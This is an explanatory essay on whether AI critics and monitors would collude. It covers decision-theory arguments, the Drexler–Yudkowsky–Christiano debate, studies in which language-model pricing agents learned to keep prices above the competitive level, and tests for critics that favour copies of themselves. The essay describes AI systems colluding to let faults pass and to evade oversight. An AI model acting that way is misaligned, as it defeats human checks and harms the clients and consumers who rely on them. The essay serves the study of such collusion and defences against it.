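Causal decision theory judges a choice only by its effects. One copy's decision does not cause the other's, so each copy treats the probability that the other keeps quiet as a fixed number, *r*. Keeping quiet earns 3*r* on average, while reporting earns 4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 3*r* + 1. Reporting is always one point better, so both copies report and earn 1 each.

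Under evidential decision theory, a copy's choice is also evidence about the other's, so if one keeps quiet, the other probably will too. If the two choose alike with probability *p*, keeping quiet earns 3*p* on average, while reporting earns *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*. Keeping quiet is better whenever *p* is above ⅔, so two near-identical copies that reason this way would both keep quiet and earn 3 each.

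Philosophers have disagreed about whether causal or evidential decision theory is right since Robert Nozick described the conflict in 1969. A client mostly needs to know which theory a trained model follows. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, some learning methods produce behaviour closer to the causal theory and others closer to the evidential one, and the philosophical debate gives designers little guidance on how to produce either.

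The client can also change the payoffs. Under a zero-sum rule, both copies get 0 whether they both report or both keep quiet, so copies whose choices are linked gain nothing from silence. If there is any chance that the other copy will choose differently, reporting is better under both theories. This protection works only if the copies care only about points.

### Which assumption each side rejects

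Drexler anticipated the argument that superintelligent systems would deduce one another's existence and then collude. He replied that they would also deduce the existence of systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors whose role is to oppose them, and would therefore correctly see collusion as risky. In the example of the ten critics, a critic could not be certain that the other nine would collude.

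Drexler has said that a client should sometimes count copies of a system as a single source of information, and that many roles call for different systems anyway. Even between copies, limits on communication can prevent any coordination that depends on new shared knowledge. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so showing that another arrangement would fail does not refute him. He and Christiano have both complained that nobody has stated the assumptions behind the claim that collusion is inevitable.

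Yudkowsky answers that nobody should expect a formal proof. He grants that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that refuses to collude, but he thinks the relevant systems are the ones developers can build with today's methods. This is a fair reply to a purely logical defence, which shows only that such a set could exist.

Yudkowsky doubts that a designer can keep very capable systems diverse and poorly informed enough to remain uncertain of one another, while Drexler doubts that a very capable system has to be an agent with far-reaching goals. A system without such goals has little to gain from a deal. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks how these would protect anyone from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks that systems given bounded tasks, such as engineering design or testing plans against simulated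 attacks, could help people build strong defences first.

David Dalrymple, who proposed a safety plan called the Open Agency Architecture, takes a position between them. He finds Drexler convincing on large, carefully designed ensembles. But he expects the probability of collusion in an unconstrained two-player game, such as debate, to approach 1 as the systems become superintelligent.

Debate is scored as a zero-sum game, so the two players cannot both raise their scores by cooperating. Dalrymple's expectation therefore holds only if the debaters want something besides winning, or can change the game so that both do well. Christiano makes a similar qualification, calling the goals in such a game nearly rather than perfectly opposed.

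Christiano's doubts that rival models would collude come from how training works. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, compares what a model did on a case with what a slightly different model would have done. If a critic let a fault pass, a version that reported it would have scored higher, so training moves the critic towards reporting. To trade favours, a critic has to give up reward now for a later benefit, which this comparison does not count.

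A theorem shows that, in well-behaved (convex) problems, the model's total score over many cases falls short of the best fixed alternative's by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of cases. If the shortfall were the square root of that number, for instance, it would be 100 points over 10,000 cases. A critic that could earn a point per case would then give up at most 1% of its reward, so it could do few favours for its rival.

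Neural networks are not convex, and Christiano acknowledges that training might produce a model that itself reasons about deals. He also advises against combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals. His argument applies best to a critic trained on the immediate result of each review. Rewarding a critic for its total score over many jobs with the same proposer could bring back the incentive to trade favours.

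### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

The best experimental evidence on collusion between AI systems comes from pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), competing sellers set prices by Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, and when the number of sellers changed.

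Q-learning programs need long training, so it was unclear whether firms would use them, but language models need no extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models each set the price for one of two competing firms in every period. Each model saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales. They instructed each model to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the competitor was a machine. The two models quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

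The wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the model's reasoning about price wars contributed to higher prices. They reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage from another run that advised avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the first experiments.

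Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in ways similar to those on Drexler's list. Most of the sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers instructed "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" sellers to consider only the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
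| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to price data than the other | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
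| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |

Most of these results agree with Drexler. Collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals, different information or different ways of learning, and with five sellers it did not last. But three sellers kept prices higher than two did, so adding a rival does not always help. A difference in model size did not help either, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, the sellers responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

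Using models from different vendors may do little to prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied markets of more than two sellers that ran on models from different vendors, and found that mixing vendors did not in itself reduce collusion. A single seller could determine how high prices went, or how stable they were. In these markets, DeepSeek's model earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Their order by tendency to raise prices was the reverse, so the models that did more to push prices up earned less of the profit.

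These results suggest that using a critic from a rival provider is a poor defence against collusion unless the critic also has a different goal or different information. It is still a sensible defence against shared errors.

Unlike competing sellers, a proposer and a critic do different jobs. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso (2026) that is closer to their situation. In that study, online platforms and the sellers on them independently learned strategies that exploited biases in customers' AI shopping agents. The strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers, although the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

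### From repeated pricing to single-use critics

These sellers met again and again, and repetition can make collusion pay even for systems that follow causal decision theory. Suppose two critics play the Prisoner's Dilemma above repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *g* that they will meet again. Each keeps quiet until the other reports a fault, and from then on reports everything. A critic that always keeps quiet can expect 3/(1 − *g*) points. One that reports at once gets 4, and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *g*/(1 − *g*). Keeping quiet is at least as good when

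*g* ≥ ⅓.

A critic that reviews one design and keeps no memory has a *g* of zero, so it cannot collude this way. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two short-sighted models priced competitively, which supports this conclusion.

Critics also differ from the sellers in that a town can keep each critic's report from the others, whereas the sellers could observe each other's prices. Both sellers profit from high prices, but a critic rewarded only for finding real faults gains nothing when a bad design passes. A critic would also normally be instructed to serve the client, not to pursue profit as the sellers were.

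The pricing results apply more directly when the same systems deal with each other repeatedly over a long period and can see each other's moves. This happens when an AI reviewer remembers past jobs and checks the same coding agent's work every day, or when two companies regularly test each other's models and publish the results. A client can weaken these conditions by rotating reviewers, clearing their memory between jobs, and not telling them whose work they are checking.

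Collusion through linked choices is a separate problem because it does not require repeated rounds. The two short-sighted sellers ran on the same model, so evidential reasoning could have led them to keep prices high even in a single round, but it did not. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about models that know their rival is a copy, because a model without that knowledge has little reason to link its choice to its rival's.

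Judging results are also hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, but this could come from shared errors rather than any intention to help.

A client can separate the two explanations by planting faults and changing only what it tells the critic about the author. Suppose a critic reports 90 of 100 planted faults when it believes a stranger wrote the design, but only 60 when it believes the author is a copy of itself. The critic can detect at least 30 of the 40 faults it did not report, so shared blindness cannot explain the difference. The critic might have learned favouritism in training rather than be making a calculated exchange, but the town would be wrong to rely on it in either case. Equal rates would be less informative, because a capable critic might recognise the test.
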